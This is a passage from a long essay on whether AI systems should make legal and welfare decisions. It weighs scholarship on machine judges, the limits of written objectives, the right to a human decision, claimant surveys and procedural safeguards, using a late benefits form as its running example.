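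Caputo notes an important point where the comparison fails. Dworkin's judge rejects a pattern that expresses no principle of justice, however well it fits, while a model's initial training picks up whatever patterns the text contains. So a system may learn what past deciders did rather than what they should have done. Suppose an office accepted 80 of every 100 late forms after surgery but only 20 of every 100 after a stay on a psychiatric ward. A model trained on its files would learn to treat surgery as a good excuse and a mental health crisis as a poor one. Imitating past decisions can filter out random variation, as it did in the New York bail study, but it can't remove a prejudice that the deciders share.

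Written principles offer some protection, but the model may have learned what "good cause" means from text that contains the same prejudice. Caputo describes language models as majoritarian for this reason, and wants the highest principles to include protection for minorities. The office could also correct the psychiatric cases before training, but someone would first have to see that the refusals were unjust, which is the kind of judgement the system was supposed to supply.

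### Estimating what people expect or intended

A model's closeness to ordinary opinion is an advantage for some legal questions, because they depend on what people think. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done or understood, and judges mostly answer from their own intuition. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments using language models in place of the human subjects, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session began with no memory of the others, so he could assign versions of a story at random, as in a clinical trial, without one session's answers influencing another's.

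The models reproduced patterns in human judgement that depart from textbook legal doctrine, which suggests that they had learned more than the doctrine. When people judge whether someone was careless, they give more weight to whether others behave the same way than to the costs and benefits of taking precautions, and the models did the same. The models also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do.

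A benefits office could use this method to find out cheaply how the public would view a delay after surgery. But Arbel found that models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than how much each one matters, and the decision on the late form depends on how much the surgery matters. He proposes that judges use the estimates as a reference point, like a dictionary, and says they may depart from them openly.

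Contracts allow a stricter test. When a contract doesn't cover what has happened, a court may have to supply the missing term, and scholars have long suspected that judges then impose their own preferences. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took three real contracts, hid a clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. They then asked lay readers, lawyers and six language models to choose the clause's effect from four options. Lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers nearly 60%, and the models 88% on average.

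General knowledge of how such deals usually go explains much of this. When the researchers gave the models only the contract's title, they were still right 68% of the time. In a further test on 119 recent contracts, the models were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial default, but only about 60% when it didn't. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and each of those clauses reversed a convention. These figures are rough because another model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

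Even so, the result partly answers the objection about copying the past. A system that only repeated defaults would have scored almost nothing on the unusual clauses, so the models must have been using the particular contract. They were still much less reliable on those clauses, which matters because claimants with unusual circumstances are the ones who most need an officer's judgement. The researchers could also check the models' answers against the hidden clauses, which the parties had written, but there is no such record of whether the man should keep his benefit.

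### Testing a machine judge by its opinions

When there is no agreed correct answer against which to check a machine's decisions, one alternative is to have experts assess them. The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), proposed a contest between a machine and, say, ten people of average ability in the same job. A panel of experts would assess everyone's work without knowing which came from the machine. If the machine did at least as well as the average human, Volokh would accept it as a judge, however it had reached its results.

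Volokh would compare the machine with the people it would replace. A machine proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, but one proposed for a lower court would face an easier standard. It would have to give written reasons, because Volokh thinks bare results would not be credible. The panel would judge how persuasive those reasons were on questions of law and on how the law applies to the facts. The system could write the best argument for each possible result and adopt the most persuasive one. Finding the facts would need a separate test. Volokh would have the machine begin by drafting opinions for human judges, and would let it decide cases if the judges kept adopting its drafts.

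The judges people actually get are a reasonable benchmark for machines. Judges at the Illinois bond hearings often gave no reasons, so a machine that always gave sensible ones might easily meet that benchmark. Posner and Saran have since run experiments that directly compare a model's rulings with those of human judges.

But persuasiveness is itself a proxy. A system trained to persuade will learn whatever arguments win over the panel, and a panel that shares the office's prejudice about psychiatric illness won't notice when an opinion relies on it. An average also doesn't show how mistakes are spread. Ten judges will make partly different mistakes, which others may catch on appeal, whereas a single system would repeat its mistake in every court. Using several models might not help much, since all six missed the same five contracts. Volokh's main practical worry is that people could hack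 the system or exploit its glitches.

### Predictability and the legal singularity

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber is attracted to the idea of having one system decide everything. He addresses his argument to textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written. He claims that all their reasons, including democracy and legitimacy, come down to predictability. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where a language model called Judge.AI decides every case. Anyone can describe a planned action to it and get a ruling in advance, and that ruling will stand if the matter comes to court.

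Human courts offer nothing like this, as the disagreements among Harris County's magistrates show. Kieffaber would even let Judge.AI flip a coin where the law's words have no settled meaning, as long as it announced the result beforehand and kept to it. People who disliked a ruling could ask the legislature to change the statute.

The conclusion follows if predictability matters more than anything else, which Kieffaber insists a consistent textualist must believe. Most people also want decisions to be right. A coin flip could settle in advance what "good cause" means without anyone weighing the reasons for or against the claimant. Advance rulings are also most useful to people who are planning something, such as a company arranging its taxes. The man with the late form didn't plan his surgery, so the earliest he could have asked was day 26, when he got home.

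The law professors Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie take the hope of legal certainty furthest in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a critical working paper from Cambridge, describes their thesis. They expect computation to produce a legal order in which practically any question has an immediate and just answer. They see uncertainty as a major source of injustice, because powerful people exploit it and poorer people can't afford advice about it. As evidence that prediction is feasible, they report that their own models forecast outcomes under one American tax doctrine with more than 90% accuracy. To critics who say computers miss something essential in legal reasoning, they reply that the software works with the same rules and facts as lawyers.

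Markou agrees that law is slow, expensive and unequal, but he argues that the proposed system would replace law while keeping its vocabulary. The time that hearings, reasons and appeals take lets people contest a rule and courts revise it. Discretion would move to the people who choose the training data, set the thresholds and handle exceptions, and a claimant would find their choices harder to challenge than an officer's decision.

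Markou also doubts that accurate prediction amounts to legal reasoning. A model can learn from past outcomes how courts usually correct errors, but courts sometimes break with precedent while applying it. He cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who points out that a new judgment can overrule earlier ones, whereas a new data point is only added to the existing data. Suppose a tribunal rules tomorrow that a psychiatric stay is good cause for a late form. Every officer must follow the ruling at once, but a model trained on 10,000 earlier refusals would now have 10,001 files, of which 10,000 still favoured refusal.

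This is a strong objection to predicting outcomes from past outcomes, but a weaker one to the methods Caputo describes. An office with a store of cases could mark the old refusals as overruled, and an office with written principles could add a line to them the same day. Either correction, however, would come from outside the system. Caputo also suggests using models to check whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of precedent. This check might expose a judge who was making up the law, but it could also flag the first tribunal to rule in favour of psychiatric patients.

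## The case that judgement cannot be turned into an objective

A benefits office could give its software a weighted objective or a store of decided cases. Both are attempts to reproduce judgement, which some philosophers and legal scholars say a system cannot do. They argue that a decision counts as judgement partly because of how someone reached it and who answers for it, so a system could match a good officer's decisions without judging. They also argue that nobody can write down a complete objective before the cases arrive. The man who returned his review form five days late after surgery is a useful test of both claims.

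### Reasons and predictions

Most objections to AI judges depend on the mistakes they make. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, assumes a perfectly accurate AI judge and argues that something would still be missing.

He imagines a court that orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. In one version the judge is a Martian who tracks every particle in the universe and works out what ink a human judge's printer would have put on the page. In another it is a "syntax monster", which predicts the same ruling from patterns in other texts. Both produce the human judge's opinion word for word. Tom then asks why he has to pay. The Martian's true answer is about particles, and the monster's is about how often some words follow others. Neither answer even tries to show that Tom owes the money. The argument runs as follows:

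1. In any legal system worth having, a judge's decision must rest on a rule, precedent or value that at least purports to justify it.
2. Data-driven AI systems reach their outputs through statistical correlations, however accurate they become.
3. A correlation may explain why an output appeared, but it doesn't purport to justify it.
4. Such systems therefore cannot give valid legal decisions.

The first premise is a minimal requirement. An officer who stops the man's benefit by mechanically applying the 28-day rule meets it, because a rule, even a bad one, is the right kind of thing to offer as a justification. The argument also permits many tools. A breathalyser supplies a fact, and the law determines what follows from it. By the same reasoning, a bail judge could treat a risk score as evidence about the defendant and then decide. A program that stopped a benefit on its own authority would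 not meet the requirement. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the payment orders that judges in some countries already copy out of software also fail to meet it.

Wittgenstein drew a related distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A parrot that happens to say "eight" after hearing "five plus three" has not done any addition. For courts, this implies that an opinion's resemblance to a judge's work is poor evidence of judging, because a judge must also understand why the rule leads to the result. Writing the reasons can also change the decision. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a judge who is sure how a case should come out until she finds that the opinion "won't write".

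Volokh's blind contest between human and machine opinions assumes that only the output matters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that Volokh asks the machine for reasons that support its result, not for the reasons that produced it. But anyone can write a respectable justification for a ruling after the fact, even for a ruling based on astrology. In many cases, several results are defensible, and one of them is right partly because a fair process chose it. If reasonable officers could decide the late form either way, the man has more reason to accept a refusal from an officer who weighed his surgery against the deadline than a forecast of what such an officer would have written.

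This answer is persuasive for hard cases and less so for easy ones. If a form arrives two years late without an excuse, any sensible process would refuse it, and the claimant loses little if nobody weighed the case.

A better reply is to challenge the argument's second premise. A judge's brain consists of cells exchanging signals, which don't justify anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that judges reason at a higher level of description than their brain cells, and that only this reasoning has to rest on rules and values. Defenders of AI can say the same about a language model. Correlations describe how training shaped the model, but at a higher level of description it might still be applying a rule. He replies that in a computer the statistics are already the higher level, above the electrical activity, but that assumes what he needs to prove.

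An office could gather some evidence by removing the principle "do not penalise people for events outside their control" from its system's instructions and checking whether the decisions change where they should. If the letters still cite surgery as an excuse but the outcomes no longer depend on it, the stated reasons do not explain the decisions. Passing this test would not settle the argument, because a perfect predictor of principled officers would pass it too. Someone would have to look inside the system and show that the principle helps produce its decisions.

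Human practice also poses a problem for the first premise. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this a powerful objection and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

Cox adds a case in which even a conscientious judge can't honestly explain a ruling. A woman sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowd and hacks it so that it swerves, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, who sues her. The judge is torn between two theories of the law that he thinks are equally likely to be correct. Under one, saving the public is a complete defence, while under the other it never excuses using a person as a mere means. A wrong ruling is a serious wrong under both theories, so he can do no better than flip a coin, and he rationally does so. But he can't say this in his opinion,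 because under both theories the case has a clear answer and a coin toss is no reason for a ruling. He therefore publishes the winning side's reasons, even though the coin decided the case.

The example weakens the common claim that people should judge because only people can give their real reasons. It weakens Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument less, because the law supplied the two options and the judge had reasons for thinking them evenly balanced. Still, the cyclist would have received an opinion without the real reason he lost, which is what people fear from a machine.

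### Having something at stake

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which is skilled calculation, from judgement, which also requires a commitment to getting things right in the world that the calculation is about. Someone judging a case must treat the file as an account of a real person that may be wrong, and must care enough to find out. Smith argues that today's AI systems reckon, often superbly, but don't judge, because nothing matters to them. He concludes that people should not give them work that requires judgement, though he does not claim that no machine could ever judge.

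Suppose the man's file records that he came home on day 26. An officer who cares whether he can eat next week may notice his shaky signature, ring to ask how he is, and learn that he spent most of those two days asleep on painkillers, which the form has no field for. Her concern makes a practical difference because it leads her to look beyond the record.

But an office can get the same benefit without the feeling by requiring a phone call before every refusal and using software to make sure nobody forgets. Officials don't reliably care, either. In the Illinois bond hearings that lasted four to six minutes, judges had little chance to look beyond the file, whatever they felt. Smith's supporters can answer that a checklist covers only the failures someone has already imagined, whereas a committed person may check something nobody listed. That is a reasonable claim about people and machines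 today, but it concerns who makes fewer mistakes, and better systems could make it false.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that a machine should not pass judgement on people, even if its verdicts were flawless. They start from the idea that citizens of a democracy are equals, so nobody should have a standing power to judge others without being open to judgement in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial before that neighbour. A machine that convicts people can't be imprisoned, lose its income or feel the shame of a conviction.

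One reply is that the reversal is often theoretical. For example, a senior judge is unlikely ever to depend on Universal Credit. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, answering a similar argument that judges must belong to the community they judge, points out that colonial judges judged people whose community they did not belong to. This shows only that outsiders can judge, and it may even help Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because few people would now defend colonial courts as a model of how citizens should treat one another.

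A stronger reply is that the people responsible for the system are the citizen's equals. The minister who approves a benefits system and the engineers who build it live under the same law as everyone else, and voters can remove the minister. If that is enough, role reversal can take place at the level of the system, and no person needs to judge each case. The disagreement is then about whether a citizen is owed an equal who decides the case or only equals who are responsible for the rules. The demand for an equal to decide the case is easy to understand for a criminal conviction, which publicly condemns someone, but it seems much weaker for the calculation of a housing allowance.

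### What lawmakers leave unsettled

Hart's point about rule-makers, which Caputo borrows, is also the most influential argument that no objective can be complete. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), written before anyone proposed an AI judge, Hart described two separate handicaps that rule-makers face, ignorance of future facts and unsettled aims.

H. L. A. Hart tested the ban on vehicles in a park with a child's electric toy car. Whoever wrote the ban wanted peace and quiet but never considered whether to give up a little of it for children's pleasure, so there is no earlier decision to look up. Somebody has to weigh the two now, and in doing so settles what the rule is for.

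The two handicaps need different remedies. An office can reduce its ignorance of facts by collecting more data. But data can't reveal an aim that nobody has formed. The bail court in the earlier example could give carers extra weight only because someone had already thought of them. Hart's argument, applied to a written objective, has three steps:

1. Whoever writes an objective must fix its terms and weights before the cases arrive.
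2. Some cases will involve conflicts between aims that the writer never considered and so never settled.
3. In those cases the objective either gives no answer or gives one that nobody has weighed, so some of the weighing has to wait for the case.

Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) also argues that relying on what an office can quantify changes the nature of the decision. A form with a box for "days in hospital" but none for pain or confusion turns the question of whether the man could reasonably have replied into a question about dates.

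Hart still saw a use for rules. A legislature can settle a question in advance for the sake of certainty, but it will then prejudge some cases blindly. Sometimes the certainty is worth it. Cox describes how the legal scholar Aziz Huq defends this trade-off with the example of self-driving cars, which at one time handled kangaroos badly. Human drivers may handle kangaroos better, but they meet far more squirrels, and people who swerve to avoid squirrels can end up in ditches. A car that handles kangaroos badly could still save lives overall.

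Suppose an office receives 10,000 late forms, of which 100 raise a question that nobody foresaw. Officers decide 90% of the ordinary cases well and 80% of the unforeseen ones. The software decides 95% of the ordinary cases well, but only 40% of the unforeseen ones.

| Who decides | Ordinary cases decided well (of 9,900) | Unforeseen cases decided well (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 8,910 | 80 | 8,990 |
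| Software | 9,405 | 40 | 9,445 |
| Software, with unforeseen cases sent to officers | 9,405 | 80 | 9,485 |

Software alone does better than officers overall, though it fails 40 more of the people whose cases are unusual. Sending those cases to officers works best, but only if something can identify them, and a system may not recognise a kind of case it has no information about.

Hart's argument has a more basic limit, which is that it shows some weighing has to wait for the case but not who or what should do it. A language model trained on general principles could read the man's letter about his painkillers and weigh it much as an officer would. So the argument is effective against a fixed formula but weak against the systems that Caputo describes. To exclude those as well, a critic has to add that a person must settle new public aims. Incompleteness alone can't support that claim, which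 also needs the argument about answerability.

### A right to a human decision, or to a better one

These arguments are behind a growing demand for a legal right to a human decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a similar right, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent.

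Huq examined the main justifications for a general right of this kind and found them all inadequate. He proposed a right to a well-made decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses the idea and suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. The reasoning is that if the concern is bias, error or disrespect, the decision should go to whichever decider, human or machine, shows less of it.

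Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means. She calls the gap normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. It differs from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can have it. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its designers want, since the designers may not know what they want. Advocates of machine decisions tend to reply that somebody should just pick a rule and build it in. Cox thinks this is irrational, and the late form can illustrate why.

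Suppose the office is 90% confident in a narrow view, on which "good cause" covers only people who could not act on the day of the deadline. It gives a 10% chance to a broad view, on which the phrase covers anyone whom illness seriously held back. If the narrow view is correct, accepting the man's form is a small mistake. If the broad view is correct, cutting off his income is a grave one, say 20 times as bad. Write $q$ for the office's confidence in the broad view, $m$ for the small mistake and $G$ for the grave one. Accepting the form has the lower expected cost when $qG > (1-q)m$, or

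$$q > \frac{m}{m+G} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.05$$

If the office has 10% confidence in the broad view, it should accept the form, even though it thinks that view is probably wrong. Software built on the narrow view would always refuse it. Such software can also go wrong when there is no need to weigh the two views against each other. If the narrow view permits either result and the broad view permits only acceptance, then both views permit acceptance, but the software might still refuse.

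The formula has the same form as the threshold for detaining a defendant, except that $q$ measures doubt about the rule instead of doubt about the facts. People who favour written objectives can therefore reply that the office should include its doubts in the objective. Cox accepts that engineers have begun to build systems that are uncertain about their goals. The figure of 20 is still a problem, because the two views may have no common scale on which to compare their mistakes, and on the narrow view the grave mistake isn't a mistake at all. Some philosophers suspect that this problem has no general solution.

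Cox's argument doesn't show that people handle this doubt well. An officer who has never considered the broad view will reject the form just as the software does. But she would ask how many cases anyone should settle at once. There is no time to deliberate before a car crash, so a self-driving car's makers have to choose a rule in advance. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. If so, fixing the answer for thousands of them gives up part of the courts' purpose. Cox doesn't claim to know, in general, when cases should be settled together.

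Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, treats consent as the test for whether AI may decide a case. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) told judges that they must embrace AI and that it will inevitably decide some cases itself. People already accept machine decisions, he said, citing eBay, which handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human involvement. An American arbitration body now offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes argued on paper, with a human arbitrator reviewing each draft award. Vos sees no objection in principle when competent commercial parties agree to such a process.

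Imposing AI rulings on people who haven't agreed to them raises a further problem. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Either way, he thinks the right to a human judge is so entrenched that only legislation could remove it. In an earlier Edinburgh lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, he argued that judicial decisions deserve special protection because they are the last stage of challenge. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final court ruling is that person's last chance to contest the result. On this view, the man with the late form may have no claim to a human officer at first, but he should eventually be able to reach a human judge.

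Another of Vos's reasons for keeping people involved is that a machine can decide in seconds, but the people affected need much longer to understand and accept the decision. He also thinks people will have to keep developing legal principles as society changes, which fits with Hart's point about unsettled aims.

Consent to automated decisions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that courts should refuse to enforce agreements to accept automated adjudication, because vulnerable people should not be induced to trade away basic rights even if they would be better off by some calculation. Two construction firms can wait for a human arbitrator, but a claimant with no money for food may have to choose between a machine's decision today and an officer's in eight weeks. If he chooses the machine, his choice is little evidence of what he thinks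 of automated decisions.

The distinction between a machine that decides and one that assists is also hard to maintain, and Vos calls this the most difficult problem in the area. A judge who receives 1,000 recommendations will be under pressure to approve them. The parties would then get a human decision in name only, without having been asked to consent to a machine's decision.

### What claimants say they want

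If consent matters, so does what the people affected would agree to. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online surveys on this question. In the first two, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The program was usually faster and usually refused more people who were entitled to benefits. In the third, participants chose between pairs of AI programs. About half of the participants answered for themselves, while the others tried to predict the opposite group's answers.

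| Survey | Participants | What the AI offered | Extra wrongful refusals accepted, on average | Claimants compared with non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987, of whom 20% claimants | 1–6 weeks faster, 5–30% more wrongful refusals | 2.4 percentage points per week saved | 5.9 points less favourable to AI |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462, of whom 48% claimants | 0–3 weeks faster, 0–20% more wrongful refusals | 5 percentage points per week saved | 5.7 points less favourable to AI |
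| US, December 2024 | 800, of whom 50% claimants | 0–50% faster, 0–50% more wrongful refusals | 0.2 percentage points per 1% of time saved | About half as much weight on speed |

Claimants were consistently less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, though the gap was modest, at about six points on a 100-point scale. In the third survey, they also cared less about speed than non-claimants did, even though they were the ones waiting for money.

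The groups also differed in how well they predicted each other's views. In the British survey, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the first American survey both groups were wrong, non-claimants by 6.4 points and claimants by 4.8. A department that bases its trade-off on general opinion, or on what its staff think claimants want, is therefore likely to give claimants more automation than they would choose.

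When the AI in the British survey was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. A small part of the preference for people therefore seems to have nothing to do with performance, though some participants may have doubted that the AI would perform as described. None of the surveys offered an AI that made fewer mistakes than people, so they can't show how claimants would respond to a machine that was clearly better.

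A right of appeal to a human did not reassure people much either. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, reports that mentioning such a right slightly increased trust. In the underlying paper, Dong and colleagues report no statistically significant effect on the choice between human and AI, although participants who were told about the right believed it existed. This counts against the hope that a human judge at the end of the process will make automated first decisions acceptable. An appeal may still protect claimants' rights, even if it does not improve their opinion of the system.

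Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon also showed no clear advantage in predicting what claimants wanted. This weakens one practical argument for role reversal, the idea that judges should be people who could find themselves in the claimant's position. The argument is that people judge better when they know what it is like to be judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own case for role reversal doesn't depend on that advantage, because it is about equality.

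### If the machine were always right

If an office had a machine that decided every claim correctly, any objection based on error or prejudice would disappear. Smith's objection would too, to the extent that it depends on committed people catching what others miss. Cox's calculation would no longer be needed to choose the result, although nobody who shared her uncertainty could confirm that the machine was right.

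Hart's argument shows that the idea of a machine that is always right is less clear than it sounds. When the first toy car arrives at the park, or the first claimant asks for time because of a parent's illness, there may be no correct answer yet, because the public has not decided what it wants. A machine that gave an answer would be making policy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a similar point about cases in which several results are defensible and the outcome is right partly because of how it was reached. In such cases, the idea of a machine that is always right has no clear meaning until someone has said who may settle the question.

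Two arguments hold in full even where a correct answer exists. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumed perfect accuracy from the start, so his argument still applies if he is right about how such machines work, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument never depended on accuracy. Vos's doubts about imposed machine decisions would also hold under current law until a legislature changed it.

Even if this argument is sound, it can be outweighed. If the perfect machine answered in a minute and the officer took eight weeks and was sometimes wrong, insisting on the officer would leave some families without money they were owed. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that courts are slow because governments choose to underfund them, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and machines. He admits that the hard question is how much people would give up to have reasons behind the decisions made about them. They might reasonably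 give up a lot when the decision is a prison sentence, but many claimants might give up almost nothing when it is a correctly calculated payment that arrives on time.

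## The case for keeping judgement with officials and changing the institution around the tool

People who hold the fourth position want judgement to stay with officials, but they don't think this is enough. An officer may be in charge of every benefit claim and still exercise very little judgement, because she has only a few minutes for each file and her manager questions her only when she departs from the software's advice. People who hold this position therefore assess the tool, the official, the written reasons, the appeal and the audit together. They think nobody can tell from the model alone whether the whole procedure serves the institution's purpose or defeats it.

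### Fairness as a property of the institution

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was disillusioned by co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misdirected. To make a category error is to apply a word to the wrong kind of thing, such as calling a judge's gavel impartial.

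"Fair" might describe an algorithm's statistics, such as whether it makes mistakes equally often for different racial groups, but those statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. It might instead describe the decisions people receive, which depend on the organisation's staff and rules as well as the algorithm.

After Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though release rates within any one county rose by similar amounts for both groups. An auditor who checked only the scores would have missed this gap, because it opened when judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

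Equal treatment can also leave an injustice in place. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the commercial tool COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Narayanan asks whether courts would have been right to use COMPAS if the two rates had matched. A defendant could still object to going to jail for something he hasn't done, or to a score he can't challenge.

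Narayanan thinks the statistics have some use. A gap in error rates can alert people to a discriminatory system, and public scrutiny has led some companies and police forces to change or drop biased tools. But he finds few well-known injustices that better statistics could have put right. In many welfare fraud cases, the accused had no explanation and no way to appeal. An automated system for detecting welfare fraud caused a scandal in the Netherlands that led the entire cabinet to resign in 2021.

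An institution can sometimes change an outcome that a tool would only predict. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (Meneceur, 2025), a study of technology in French courts by a French magistrate and academic, describes a service that texts people reminders of their summonses. The service cut missed appointments by 30% and also revealed that the summonses were unclear. A non-appearance score attributes a missed date to the defendant, when a badly written summons may be part of the cause.

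### Setting goals in public

In his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed that administrators can't say in the abstract how much accuracy they would give up for speed. They discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan draws on this essay to argue that a picture of government common among people who favour automation is wrong from the start. In that picture, policymakers choose a goal, experts find the best policy for it, and staff carry the policy out, so software could take over everything after the first step.

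This challenges the written objective described earlier, whose weights someone has to fix in advance. A judge might say that misconduct is four times as bad as needless detention, then see how many people that weighting would jail needlessly, and change her mind. Advocates of written objectives can answer that she learned something from the calculation. Narayanan partly agrees. He wants people to set goals while a model is being built, so that they can see what each choice would do.

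He also wants more measurement in some places. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. This amounts to a very large $W$ in the earlier formula. Other methods might give a different figure, but a court that has seen this one can no longer treat its threshold as a technical detail.

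The danger is values laundering, in which an institution makes a contested value choice through a technical system and presents the result as a neutral finding. This can happen without bad faith if officials leave the objective to engineers, who have no authority to choose it and may pick whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the move to algorithms has favoured total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public awareness or debate.

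### The scrutable state

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), who has also compared judges with language models, proposes a body of law to keep such choices visible. He begins with a dilemma he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but expertise makes decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. Since the 1880s, American law has responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure, and these demands have piled up. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

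Caputo wants government to be scrutable, meaning that outsiders can understand it well enough to oversee it. They should be able to see the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and who is responsible for it. AI could help by translating technical material and exposing hidden assumptions. For example, a parliamentary committee using such a system to examine a fraud model might find that the model's threshold makes sense only if delaying an honest claimant is a quarter as bad as paying a fraudulent one. It would be up to the committee to debate whether that ratio is right.

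He proposes three legal changes. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Courts would defer to proper audits that measure an agency's tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

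Without the rule on updates, a technician could change a setting and greatly increase the number of people above the threshold for detention. In the New Mexico figures, lowering the threshold from 50% to 33% puts about four times as many people above it. A legislature would have to pass a law in public to do the same.

Deference to audits is more worrying because a claimant challenges a single decision, which an audit of the whole system doesn't settle. If an audit finds that a tool is right 95% of the time, a court that defers to it can't help people whose cases fall in the other 5%, so audits can't replace individual appeals. The dossier might also add to the defensive paperwork that Caputo complains about. He replies that one evaluation can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

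### Five choices about procedure

A benefits office or a bail court can apply these ideas through a few practical choices, each guarding against a particular failure.

Limiting which decisions the tool may touch stops software from moving beyond clerical work into decisions about people's rights. A Spanish decree-law of 2023 lets software carry out simple acts that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages or archiving closed files. It also lets software draft rulings, but a draft has no legal force until the competent authority validates it. A benefits office could let software work out that a review form is five days late, but not whether surgery was good cause for the delay. It could also let software accept late forms but never refuse them, because a mistaken refusal may leave someone without food, while a mistaken acceptance costs the office some money.

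An officer who sees the score first may look only for facts that fit it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The office could have her record a provisional view before showing her the score, then ask her to explain any change. This takes longer, and she may cling to her first view, but it produces a better record. In the shoplifting example, a note made before the score appeared would help show whether the judge had believed the hospital story.

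Hiding the score from officers altogether, as the DWP does with its advances model, protects their independence but also stops them from noticing when a score is based on a wrong fact.

It is safer to require officials to give written reasons both when they follow the tool and when they override it, and to require that those reasons refer to the person's circumstances. Many offices would naturally ask for reasons only when an official overrides the tool, which makes agreement easier and encourages rubber-stamping. Under the safer rule, an official could write "home for only two days before the deadline, and still weak", but not just "high risk score". The Illinois reform suggests that the law can make giving reasons routine.

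People need a real way to contest a decision, or errors in the data will go uncorrected. A claimant needs to know that a tool played a part and what facts it used, and needs to reach someone with the power to change the decision. If the claimant has no savings, payments must also continue in the meantime. The DWP's approach makes it harder to inform claimants, because officers who don't know that a model picked a request can't tell them. The department would have to do so separately, after the decision.

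Appeals also miss everyone who doesn't appeal. If an office wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 appeal and 15 win, then 85 wrong refusals remain. The office can find out about them only by re-examining a random sample of its decisions.

An official who overrides an AI tool corrects only one case, and a tool with a systematic error will repeat it in others. Someone therefore needs the power to switch the tool off, and the office should decide beforehand what error rate would trigger a shutdown. That power shouldn't rest only with a manager whose savings target depends on the tool.

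All five choices take staff time, which Narayanan says is why agencies and vendors resist them. He has seen few attempts to measure the cost of human involvement, although that cost can make a less accurate model the better choice. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year with a simple model that gets 600 wrong. A complex model would get only 500 wrong, but its output is hard to explain, so each of 1,000 appeals would take three hours instead of one. The office would spend 2,000 extra hours to avoid 100 errors. If it kept the simple model, staff could use those hours to re-read 4,000 random files at half an hour each. Those files would contain about 240 wrong decisions, and correcting even half of them would fix more errors than the complex model avoids.

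### What the French reports recommend

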